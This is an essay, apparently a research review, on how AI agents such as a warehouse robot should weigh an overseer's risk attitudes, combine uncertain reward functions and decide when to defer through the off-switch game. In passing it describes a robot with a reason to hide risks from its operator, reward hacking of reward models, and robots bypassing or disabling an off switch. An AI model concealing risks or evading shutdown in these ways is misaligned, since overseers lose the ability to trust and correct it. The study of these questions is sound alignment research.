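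The tail-watcher may have made no such mistake. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that people like her can be fully rational. After an operator judges how good and how likely each result is, she still has to combine these judgements into a value for the whole gamble. An average weights each result by its probability alone, and Buchak sees no special reason to prefer this to a method that gives worse results extra weight. Buchak compares the choice to sharing benefits among a person's possible future selves. The operator's future self whose stack topples and the one whose grasp goes well both have a claim, and the operator may give the unlucky self's claim more weight.

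Buchak thinks risk aversion can be unreasonable even when it is consistent, as with someone who never drives anywhere because she might have an accident. So a robot could treat risk aversion as a legitimate preference without copying its extreme forms.

Some defenders of expected utility argue that only their theory satisfies the axioms of rational choice, or that people who follow it do better in the long run. Others accept the cautious choices but deny that they require a new theory. Mogensen (2024) cites two such proposals in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Raiffa (1968) counts regret as part of the outcome, and Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) let people care about the chances themselves as well as the results.

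These proposals have different consequences for the robot. If every accident would cause the operator regret as bad as losing more than about 182 points, the fast grasp has a negative average score, and even a robot that maximises the average should halt. But she might feel no regret if she never learned that she could have prevented the accident, so such a robot would have a reason to hide the risk from her. Hiding the risk would not help if she cares about the chances themselves, or if she weights bad results more heavily, as Buchak's theory allows.

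Even if an overseer's risk aversion is rational, it doesn't follow that an AI must copy it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes a bet that could lose all her savings. The bet pays off, and she ends up with slightly more than safe investments would have earned. She has lost something she values if she minds people taking risks with her savings, but not if her caution was only a strategy for getting money. Buchak describes attitudes to risk as part of how people pursue their goals. On that view, an assistant could pursue the same goals with a different attitude to risk.

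### A proxy or a tool

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three views about choosing for someone else: the chooser may act on any rational attitude to risk, must adopt one particular attitude, or must defer to the attitude of the person affected. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán build on these views in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, where they describe two models of how an AI agent relates to its user.

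In the first model, the AI is the user's proxy and copies her attitude to risk. For example, if an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in her name took much bigger risks than she would, it would misrepresent her to everyone she deals with. Copying her attitude also makes it easier for her to accept responsibility for what the assistant does. And if she cares about risk for its own sake, an assistant with a different attitude harms her even when its gambles succeed.

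In the second model, the AI is an off-the-shelf tool, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to the menu of funds in a pension plan. In one broker's example covering 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Savers can compare the portfolios' past returns and losses before choosing, but the menu excludes extremes such as putting everything in stocks. Developers can likewise test which attitudes work well and exclude reckless ones. A setting used by thousands of people also builds up a track record, which an agent tuned to one person lacks.

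The warehouse robot is closer to a tool, because nobody takes its grasps as a statement of the operator's views. Its manufacturer could offer a few settings and publish how many stacks topple and how many items the robot picks under each. The operator could then choose a setting without answering questions about lotteries. But the settings would probably be too coarse to match her attitude to risk exactly. An operator who focuses on the worst outcomes and one who goes by averages disagree about few racks, so both might pick the same setting.

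A developer can also describe the attitude in words. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) starts from a first-person description of the desired agent, for which money, computing power and other assets have "steeply diminishing marginal utility". This description concerns resources that the AI itself controls. It also describes how additional resources become less valuable to the agent as it gains more, which Dyer and Sarin distinguish from an attitude to risk, so the same wording would not reproduce the tail-watcher's caution.

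Clatterbuck and colleagues don't choose one model for every use. Their firmer conclusions are about responsibility, which they think users and developers usually share. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, a child robs a bank under an adult's supervision. The child does most of the work, but the adult is accountable. Accountability for what an AI does similarly depends on who supervises it. A driver whose job is to watch a self-driving car and take over if necessary may be accountable for a crash. If the manufacturer monitors the car and the passenger can't intervene, the manufacturer bears more of the responsibility.

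A developer can't escape responsibility just by naming a human supervisor. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that she believed was on. She was the only one charged, although Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that Uber had supported her well enough to make her morally responsible. They advise developers to publish track records, make clear who is responsible for what, and limit the attitudes to risk that an agent can adopt. Building a faithful proxy might reduce a developer's legal liability, but in their view the developer would still be morally responsible for helping reckless users take bigger risks.

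### When other people bear the risk

The case for copying the operator's attitude to risk is strongest when she alone bears the risk. A toppled stack reduces her output, but it could also injure a picker in the aisle who never agreed to her attitude. A bold operator can accept delays and blocked aisles for herself, but her tolerance for risk does not entitle the robot to endanger the picker.

An AI that copies a cautious person's attitude to risk can also endanger others. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very averse to being late. Her self-driving car drives 30 mph over the speed limit because it calculates that this gives her the best chance of arriving on time. Requiring risk aversion is therefore not enough to protect bystanders, and a developer also needs to limit the harm itself. For example, the robot could refuse to make a fast grasp while anyone is in the aisle,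 whatever the operator's attitude to risk.

An average also doesn't reflect how a risk is shared. Suppose one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either. Thoma notes that, under expected utility, choosing a particular one of them to harm appears to be no worse than tossing a coin to decide, although the coin toss seems fairer. A robot that made all its risky grasps above the same picker could have an excellent average and still treat that picker unfairly.

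### One retrieval or a thousand

Thoma is mainly concerned with a conflict between the user and the people who design or regulate the AI. A user may face a dangerous choice once in her life, but a designer decides how thousands of copies of the AI will handle that choice. Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom the AI should act for.

Thoma illustrates this with an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the first, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer must make 100 such choices at once, all in the same way. The cautious policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of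 saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that the designer should choose the risky policy.

The fast grasp behaves in the same way. Suppose the robot makes it 1,000 times, each at a different rack with an independent 30% chance of being hazardous. The total averages +49,000 on the tail-watcher's scale of value. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is about 617 points for one grasp. It grows only with the square root of the number of grasps, because independent results partly cancel out, so for the total it is about 19,500. Halting every time would yield zero, and the chance of the total falling below that is about 0.6%. The tail-watcher would refuse each grasp on its own, but if she judged all 1,000 as a package, its value under her own formula would be about +47,600.

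This result depends on the racks failing independently. If all the brackets came from one faulty batch, the racks might all be hazardous together. Each rack would still have a 30% chance of being hazardous, but the 1,000 grasps would amount to one large gamble.

| How the racks fail | Average total | Chance of a total below zero | Value to the tail-watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | +49,000 | 0.6% | +47,600 |
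| In independent groups of ten | +49,000 | 20% | +44,900 |
| All together | +49,000 | 30% | −4,300 |

When all the racks share one fault, repetition does not reduce the risk, and the tail-watcher values the package at exactly 1,000 times the value of a single grasp. Even small groups of racks that share a fault make a loss much more likely. One robot making the grasps in sequence can stop when the first toppled stack reveals the fault, but a thousand robots working at once cannot. Copies of the same AI may also share errors in software or judgement. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite flash crashes in financial markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of the harm that fast, correlated systems can do.

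Even when the racks are independent, the argument applies only to risk aversion. The harm-weigher values the 1,000 grasps at −26,600 on average, and has about an 87% chance of ending up worse off than if the robot had halted every time. A designer who overrides her vetoes because "it averages out" will cause her a large, predictable loss. The exponential operator also refuses the package of 1,000 grasps, which she values at −11,200, just as she would refuse a pair. Thoma would probably consider that unreasonably cautious, given how likely the package is to produce a net gain.

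Both ways of resolving the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If designers copy individual users' caution, the combined results will almost certainly be worse. If they follow averages, users are subject to choices they would not have made, and companies or governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma thinks this also makes it difficult to share responsibility between designers and users. It seems unfair to blame a designer for the extra deaths that users' caution causes across a fleet, or to blame a user for a gamble that makes sense only across the fleet.

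The conflict is less severe in the warehouse than on the road. Thoma notes that individuals who face the same risk very often may also have reason to decide by the average outcome, and an operator might oversee 1,000 retrievals herself. The robot could show her the likely total outcome of all 1,000 and ask whether she still wants to halt each one.

### Caution when the attitude is unknown

A robot that has just met its operator can't copy her attitude to risk. Buchak proposes assuming in such cases that the person has the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless you know otherwise. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People may reasonably choose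 either for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice.

Her reason is that people need a stronger justification for a choice that turns out badly. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor excuse if heat leaves him in intense pain, but "heat might have made it much worse" is a better one if ice leaves him in moderate pain. Knowing that he would have taken the risk himself is a different justification, so the default no longer applies.

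The default could make the warehouse robot extremely cautious. As Mogensen reports, Buchak suggests that it is close to the limit of what is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of cases as about the better half. One risk function that fits this is r(P) = P^2.585. A robot using it would halt the fast grasp whenever the chance of a hazardous rack exceeded about 12%. At 20%, the robot would refuse the grasp even though it averages +176 and all three cautious operators would allow it. Buchak acknowledges that someone could argue for a milder default.

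Clatterbuck and colleagues object to the asymmetry because assuming that it is worse to expose someone to a loss than to deny her a gain is already risk-averse. A client can also reasonably complain about an overcautious financial planner who deprives her of a chance at higher returns. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a riskier option for another person even if it does not have the highest expected value. She finds this easiest to justify when all the options are bad, as they might be if a stack were already leaning and likely to fall whatever the robot did.

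Choosing for several people raises a further problem, which Mogensen illustrates with two people who both have the preferences Allais described. A lottery decides how much money each receives under one of two plans:

| Plan | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| E | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 11% chance of $1 million |
| F | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million |

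Both people prefer what they get under F. But in Mogensen's lottery, both plans give the same two amounts for any given ticket, though sometimes to different people. A robot that considers only the overall result would be indifferent between the plans, while one that respects each person's attitude to risk would choose F. Buchak's default covers choices for a single person, so it doesn't settle which method to use. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that her approach to distributing benefits, once extended to uncertain prospects, can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences. A warehouse robot has this problem whenever a grasp puts more than one picker at risk.

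The default also doesn't specify how much the robot must know before it can be less cautious. Its posterior may assign 90% probability to a bold operator without ruling out a very cautious one. The robot needs a separate rule for choosing an action under that uncertainty, because uncertainty about which operator it has is different from any one operator's attitude to risk.

Current language models differ in how cautious they are when choosing for an unknown person. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or none. When choosing for a human, the models had to estimate what that person would prefer. Kimi K3 valued the flip at 7.8 sure tokens for a human and 9.6 for itself, and Claude Opus 5 valued it at 8.0 and 9.1. GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.5 in both cases, which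 counts as risk-neutral in the test. Five models distinguished between a human and themselves, and all five were more cautious for the human. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, was slightly risk-seeking for itself and roughly neutral for the human. If each token is equally valuable, Buchak's suggested limit would put the flip at 3.3 tokens, far below even the most cautious model's figure.

A model's attitude to risk in one test may not carry over to another. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of a gamble's average value to avoid risk when the average was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. A developer who tested it only on small sums would underestimate its caution with large ones. In another test, Claude Opus 5 managed a teachers' pension fund and chose a sure 6% annual return over an even chance of 12% or 2%. Its stated reason was that the teachers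 had not consented to the risk and could not easily change their retirement plans. This reasoning resembles Buchak's argument for caution, but Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reveal why a model made its choice.

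## Choosing an action under several possible reward functions

Suppose the operator has left the floor and the robot cannot contact her. Its posterior still contains several overseer types, and it has to either make the fast grasp or leave the item on the shelf. The obvious rule is to multiply the grasp's value to each type by that type's probability and add the products. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, calls this sum "expected expected utility" because it averages twice, over the results of an action and over the possible utility functions.

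### When the average reward function is enough

If every type goes by plain averages, the robot can take the two averages in either order:

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x) R_θ(x) = Σ_x P(x) [Σ_θ P(θ) R_θ(x)]

Here x ranges over the possible results, and the part in brackets is the average reward function. The robot behaves exactly as if it were certain that this average was the operator's reward function.

In the earlier example, even odds between a safety weight of 1 and a weight of 2 gave the grasp an average reward of −77. A robot certain that the weight was 1.5 would get the same figure, as would one that gave even odds to 0 and 3. This also holds for plans with many steps, because a plan's total reward is linear in the reward function, a property that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses throughout its treatment of uncertain rewards. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore ignores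 its own uncertainty about the reward function, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out.

The equivalence holds only if the robot cannot learn more about the reward, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) stress in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot unsure whether a weight is 1 or 2 can gain from evidence that would be useless to a robot certain it is 1.5. In Tong's model, the robot sees whether a stack topples but not how many points the operator lost, and it can find out whether she would have stepped in only by asking. A robot that never asks therefore learns nothing about her values, however many grasps it makes, and can choose its actions using only the average reward function. A real operator can reveal more without being asked, for example by shouting at a spill.

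The shortcut also fails for the tail-watcher, because no fixed set of values reproduces her preferences. The robot can still average her total with the other types' totals, but it has to evaluate each proposal separately for her.

### The common-scale problem

Averaging across types only makes sense if their values are on a comparable scale, and choices alone cannot establish that scale. If the robot multiplied all of one type's values by ten, that type would still make the same choices, but it would count ten times as much in the average. Boutilier showed that decisions based on expected expected utility depend on how each type's values are scaled.

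Suppose the robot considers two types who share Tong's riskless values. One is risk-neutral and values the fast grasp at +49. The other has exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.001, so she is more than three times as risk-averse as the exponential operator in the earlier examples. For her,

0.21e^1 + 0.06e^0.7 + 0.065 + 0.105e^(−0.2) + 0.56e^(−0.5) = 1.1823.

Her expected utility is (1 − 1.1823)/0.001, or about −182.3, and her certainty equivalent is −ln(1.1823)/0.001, or about −167.5. The robot could put the two types on a common scale in at least three ways:

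- It could match the slopes of the two utility functions at zero, so that a tiny improvement on a normal pick counts equally for both types.
- It could use certainty equivalents, which state what the grasp is worth to each type in sure points.
- It could give a toppled stack a utility of 0 and a clean fast pick a utility of 1 for both types.

| Scale | Grasp minus halting, neutral type | Grasp minus halting, cautious type | Belief in the cautious type at which the robot stops | Average at a 25% belief |
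|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes matched at zero | +49 | −182.3 | 21.2% | −8.8, halts |
| Certainty equivalents | +49 | −167.5 | 22.6% | −5.1, halts |
| Utilities from 0 to 1 | +0.0327 | −0.0863 | 27.5% | +0.0029, proceeds |

When the robot assigns a 25% probability to the cautious type, whether it makes the grasp depends only on which of the three scales is used. Further vetoes or answers from the operator could not show which scale is right, because each type makes the same choices under all three.

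Boutilier found a condition under which the average makes sense, which *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) calls extremum equivalence. It holds when everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and everyone's utility function gives those outcomes the same two values. The 0-to-1 scale meets this condition in the warehouse.

But that scale depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose an engineer adds an outcome that cannot happen at the present rack, a collapse that also wrecks the conveyor, worth −2,500. The robot becomes bolder, and its stopping point rises from 27.5% to 50.9%. This happens because the cautious type minds the new outcome so much that it takes up most of her scale, which shrinks the difference between grasping and halting.

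Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found the same difficulty in ratings of computer-written text. Two people rating on a scale from 0 to 100 may use different parts of it, so an average can favour the preferences of whoever spreads their scores more widely. Showing everyone a perfect and a terrible example can set the ends of the scale for translation, but not for story-writing, because good stories differ too much for one to serve as the standard.

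Certainty equivalents do not change when an impossible outcome is added, and they suit this example because the two types differ only in their attitude to risk. They help less if the types differ in safety weight. A type with a weight of 2 may mind accidents twice as much as Tong's operator, which makes the grasp's value −203. Or she may mind accidents equally and care half as much about output, which makes it −101.5. She makes the same choices either way, but the robot would stop when the probability of her type reached 19.4% on the first reading and 32.6% on the second. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) reaches a similar general conclusion, that one set of observed preferences can have several comparable representations, each with a different unit.

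The robot could avoid the problem by combining the types' choices instead of their utilities, which *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes requires no common scale. If it assigned the cautious type a 25% probability, it might make the grasp three times out of four. But this method ignores the size of the stakes. A type with a 10% probability would determine the action a tenth of the time, whether the grasp would mildly annoy her or ruin her. An engineer who wants stakes to count has to choose a scale, and should check whether a different one would change the decision.

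### Rules that guard against the wrong type

Averaging over the types can favor an action that suits a likely type even if an unlikely type would suffer badly from it. Several other rules give unlikely types more protection. They are easiest to compare using certainty equivalents for the neutral and cautious types.

The worst-case rule scores each option by its value to the type who likes it least. The grasp scores −167.5 and halting scores zero, so the robot halts even if the cautious type has a probability of one in a million.

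The robot also halts under minimax regret, which the earlier examples used to choose questions, because proceeding could lose 167.5 points if the operator is the cautious type, while halting could lose only 49 if the operator is the neutral type. If the rack instead has a 22% chance of being hazardous, the grasp is worth +150.6 to the neutral type and −41.6 to the cautious type. The robot still halts under the worst-case rule, but under minimax regret it proceeds, because 41.6 is the smaller possible loss. Neither rule uses the probabilities of the types, so a robot that follows minimax regret makes this grasp even if it is 99% sure that the operator is the cautious type.

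The tail average does use them. The robot ranks the types by how much they like the grasp and averages over a fixed worst share of its belief. With a 10% belief in the cautious type, the worst 30% consists of that 10% and another 20% from the neutral type:

(0.10 × (−167.5) + 0.20 × 49) / 0.30 ≈ −23

The robot therefore halts at the original rack, although the plain average is +27. A compromise rule weights the plain average and the tail equally. The next table shows the highest belief in the cautious type at which each rule still allows the grasp.

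| Rule | 30% chance of a hazard | 22% chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 22.6% | 78% |
| Half average, half tail | 10.4% | 57% |
| Tail average, worst 30% of belief | 6.8% | 23.5% |
| Minimax regret | never allows it | always allows it |
| Worst case | never allows it | never allows it |

Minimax regret can also recommend choosing an action at random, which would make the robot hard for people on the floor to predict. In the earlier case of a safety weight between 1 and 2, always halting risked a regret of 49. Making the grasp with a probability of 19.4% lowers the largest expected regret to 39.5, the lowest the robot can achieve.

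### The worst case depends on the zero point

The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it does need a zero point for each type. So far halting has been worth zero to both. If an engineer instead sets the grasp to zero for both types, halting is worth −49 to the neutral type and +167.5 to the cautious one. The worst score for halting is now −49 and the worst for the grasp is zero, so the robot proceeds, although nothing about either operator has changed. Rankings by average value or regret don't depend on the zero point, because adding a constant to all of one type's values leaves the differences between options unchanged.

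Researchers in preference robust optimisation, which deals with decision-makers whose utility functions are only partly known, often use the 0-to-1 scale. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) remarks that this scale does not affect preferences. That is true of any one utility function, but the worst-case rule compares different functions. On this scale the grasp scores 0.699 for the neutral type and 0.727 for the cautious one, while halting scores 0.667 and 0.814. The grasp has the higher worst score, so the robot goes ahead. A risk-averse curve always lies above a straight line with the same endpoints, so the lowest score always belongs to the neutral type, and the rule meant to protect the cautious operator never takes her preferences into account.

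Taking the worst certainty equivalent avoids this. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) describes a model of this kind, under which the robot halts because the cautious type's certainty equivalent is −167.5. Even on a sensible scale, worst-case decisions can be far too conservative when the list of plausible utility functions is long. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) addresses this by narrowing some of the ranges that the answers leave open.

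### Risk-averse planning in Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* applied the worst-case rule to reward functions that a designer has written badly. In its main example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps with grass and dirt, and does not think of lava. The robot uses what she wrote as evidence about what she wants. It works out how the written function would make it behave on the training maps, then gives each possible true reward function a probability that rises with how well that behaviour scores under it. Two functions that differ only in whether they penalise lava give the behaviour the same score, because the training maps contain no lava, so the robot cannot rule out either.

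The robot then samples reward functions from its posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case score. It can take the worst case once for the whole route or separately at every step, which is more conservative because the worst score can come from a different reward function each time. Suppose one reward function scores the two steps of a retrieval −10 and +30, and another scores them +30 and −10. The plan totals +20 under both, but its step-by-step worst case is −20, so the robot would reject it. In the experiments, though, the step-by-step version was much more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a small sample rarely contains one reward function that gives every kind of terrain a low score.

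They also recognised the zero-point problem and compared three solutions. The robot could score routes relative to staying where it started, to typical behaviour on the training maps, or to the other available routes. Typical training behaviour worked best, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps. In the warehouse, the equivalent reference point would be an ordinary retrieval of the kind the engineer had in mind, which would be less useful at an unusual rack.

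Lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot that used the posterior entered it less often than one that followed the written reward function literally. It avoided lava reliably when each terrain had its own sensor reading, and mostly avoided it when terrain appeared only as 50 raw numbers. It did worse when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. These tests used small simulated grids. The method also has a limit that a larger test would not remove, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer about unfamiliar things.

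### A tail average over the posterior

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) propose BROIL, a compromise between optimising for the average and for the worst case. BROIL calculates a plan's average total reward under each reward function in the posterior. It then maximises a weighted mixture of the plain average of those totals and their tail average, with weights chosen by the user.

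In one simulation, a factory had to decide whether to replace machine parts at a known typical cost or let the machines age, which was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The method sampled 2,000 reward functions. It never replaced parts when all the weight was on the average. With all the weight on the worst 1%, it sometimes replaced parts in middle-aged machines and always replaced them in the oldest. Intermediate settings gave up a little average reward for much better results in the worst cases.

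A second simulation showed that a cautious rule may not produce cautious-looking behaviour. A demonstrator had crossed a grid on white squares only, so the penalty for red squares remained uncertain. When Brown and colleagues maximised the tail average of the total reward, the plan took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a long detour over them was risky too. When they instead maximised the tail average of the gain over the demonstrator, the plan avoided red altogether.

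BROIL beat two earlier methods in this test, but Brown and colleagues scored all three on the posterior that BROIL had used for planning. The result therefore shows that BROIL makes the trade-off it was designed to make, but not that the demonstrator would have preferred the outcome.

Brown and colleagues turned the method into a linear program, and a laptop solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) then extended the method to continuous movements. Minimax regret is much harder to compute. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that minimising it over uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) produces a set of acceptable actions for each situation instead of a single plan. Any choice from these sets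 keeps the loss below a fixed limit under every candidate model.

### Several reward models for a language model

Developers who train language models on human ratings face a similar choice. They first train a reward model to predict the ratings, but the language model may then learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores.

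Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that three popular ways of combining scores come from one formula:

effective reward = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

Here r is the uncertain reward, and a smaller β means more caution. This is the exponential operator's certainty equivalent with a coefficient of 1/β, except that the uncertainty is now about what people want. A very large β gives the average, and β near zero gives the worst case. Pratt's approximation, here the average minus the variance divided by 2β, is exact if r is normally distributed.

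If the AI assigns a 10% probability to the cautious type, the fast grasp scores +27 for a very large β, −58 for β = 50 and −144 for β = 10. The variance shortcut gives −183 for β = 10, which is lower than the grasp's value to either type. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, but still recommend the shortcut for small groups of reward models, where the full formula is too sensitive to a single low score.

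The evidence on such penalties is mixed. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), penalizing variance while fine-tuning GPT-2, a small and old language model, cut the measured risk from 0.29 to 0.05. The relative benefit was smaller for another model when the rewards covered a narrower range. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset can make reward hacking worse when the model later continues to learn online.

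All these methods depend on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone cannot reveal an error that every judge shares. By their formula, averaging ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent judges. Likewise, if none of the warehouse robot's candidate reward functions includes the pickers' fear of a fast-moving arm, every rule in the table will ignore that fear, including the worst-case rule.

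### Counting the same worry twice

The same mathematics can describe an overseer's aversion to bad results and an AI's caution about misjudging her reward function. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that maximises the average reward over the worst share of a model's responses. This method assumes the reward model is correct and uses the tail average to guard against bad responses. BROIL uses a tail average to guard against a wrong reward function, and Brown and colleagues say they do not try to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

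The operator's dislike of accidents is separate from the robot's caution about misjudging her. If the robot knew her type for certain, it would still have to account for her dislike of accidents, but it would have no reason for that caution. A tail average over types has this property because, with only one type, it equals that type's own value.

Engineers can easily count an overseer's risk aversion twice. Suppose the robot works for the tail-watcher, who halts the fast grasp once the chance of a hazard passes 29.7%. The engineer fits a risk-neutral model to her vetoes and concludes that the tail-watcher multiplies harms by 1.21. This model predicts her vetoes well because the multiplier already includes her risk aversion. The engineer then learns from a questionnaire that the tail-watcher puts 6% of her weight on the worst 30% of cases, and adds that to the planner. The robot now halts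 at 25.8%. At a rack with a 28% chance of a hazard, it scores the grasp at −34 and leaves the item, although the grasp is worth +23 to her.

Stacking tail averages has a similar effect. If the robot averages the worst 30% of results for each type and then the worst 30% of types, its decision depends on only 9% of the cases it considers possible. An engineer who chose 30% both times may not realise how cautious the combination is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards both when its models disagree and when human raters do. The two kinds of disagreement can overlap, because inconsistent ratings may cause the models trained on them to disagree.

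Applying both kinds of caution is sometimes justified. With a 10% belief in the cautious type, the tail average over types raises her share of the decision from 10% to 33%. Her score of −167.5 already includes her full dislike of accidents, so that dislike cannot also justify the larger share. But the robot may have a separate reason to distrust its estimates, especially if it picks the highest-scoring of many proposals, because it will often have overrated that one. Under Afrin and Shihab's bound, the robot can overrate the best-looking of 100 proposals by up to about 152 points on average if its errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 50 points. A larger safety weight would correct this poorly, because the robot may have overestimated how much the operator values speed.

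## When to proceed, ask or leave the decision to the overseer

When the operator can be reached again, the robot can ask her whether to use the fast grasp instead of guessing what she would want. Asking takes time, and she may choose badly, so it isn't always worthwhile. The standard model of whether to ask is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced.

### The off-switch game

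The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act directly, without giving her a chance to stop it. The result is worth U.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth zero.
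- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

These options correspond to proceeding, deferring and dropping the proposal. The robot scores each of them by its value to the human.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. A robot that defers therefore gets U in the good cases and zero in the bad ones, for an average of E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, it would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching itself off. The gain from deferring is the difference:

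gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If E[U] is positive, the robot would otherwise have acted, so the gain is the average harm that the overseer's vetoes prevent. If E[U] is negative, the robot would have dropped the proposal, so the gain is the average benefit of the actions she approves. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

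This holds even if the robot is fairly sure that the action is good, because a rational human vetoes only actions that are bad for her. Her veto therefore carries information about U, unlike a random failure. If a faulty relay stopped the robot half the time, whatever it was doing, a proposal that averages +50 would be worth only 25, so the robot would do better to bypass the relay. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a robot with a fixed objective accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

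The size of the gain depends on how uncertain the robot is. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[max(U, 0)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 100, this comes to 69.8, so deferring gains about 20 points. With a standard deviation of 300, it comes to 146.3 and the gain is about 96.

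The gain is the same for a mean of −50, so a robot that would drop a proposal if it decided alone can still have reason to mention it to the operator.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot certain of a human's preferences may still need an off switch, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't. The operator might have seen a colleague step into the aisle. (A robot that knows of a danger she cannot see has a different problem.)

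### The cost of asking

The original game has no penalty for waiting. With an ask cost, the robot should defer only if the gain from deferring exceeds that cost. At Tong's ask cost of 100, neither of the two gains above is large enough, so the robot proceeds in both cases, even though the chance that the operator would have stopped it is 31% with the smaller standard deviation and 43% with the larger one. Asking becomes worthwhile only when the standard deviation reaches about 309.

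Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study such costs in a game where the human first sends the robot comparisons between options, and the robot learns her utilities from them. If messages are costly and the robot has no uncertainty left, it never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They interpret this as the robot disabling its off switch, and conclude that a human who values the switch should not treat sending messages to the robot as a cost.

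A robot can act without asking permission and still leave its off switch working. The off-switch game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as one action, but a warehouse can separate them. An engineer can count the time lost to each interruption and still give the operator a stop button, which delays the robot only when she presses it. If the operator is rational, the robot has no reason to block the button, since leaving it in place causes no delay. But the button helps only if she notices the problem in time, and she may have a second or less to stop a fast grasp.

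### When the overseer's answer could change the action

Consulting the overseer can be worthwhile only if some plausible overseer types would approve the proposal and others would reject it. A large standard deviation is not enough. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be worth +100 or +900 to her. The standard deviation is 400, but she would approve the proposal either way, so the gain from consulting her is zero. As Tong points out, a robot that asks someone who will say yes regardless incurs the ask cost and then does what it would have done anyway. If the proposal is instead equally likely to be worth −50 or +150, the standard deviation is only 100, but the gain is 25 because she would reject the proposal if it were worth −50.

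Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language-model agents in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They consider the key question during a long task to be whether intervening now would change the outcome, rather than how likely the task is to fail.

The range of disagreement can be narrow, as the two types from the common-scale example show. The neutral type goes by averages, and the cautious type has exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.001. The table uses certainty equivalents to measure the grasp, though other scales are possible, and the robot assigns a 25% probability to the cautious type.

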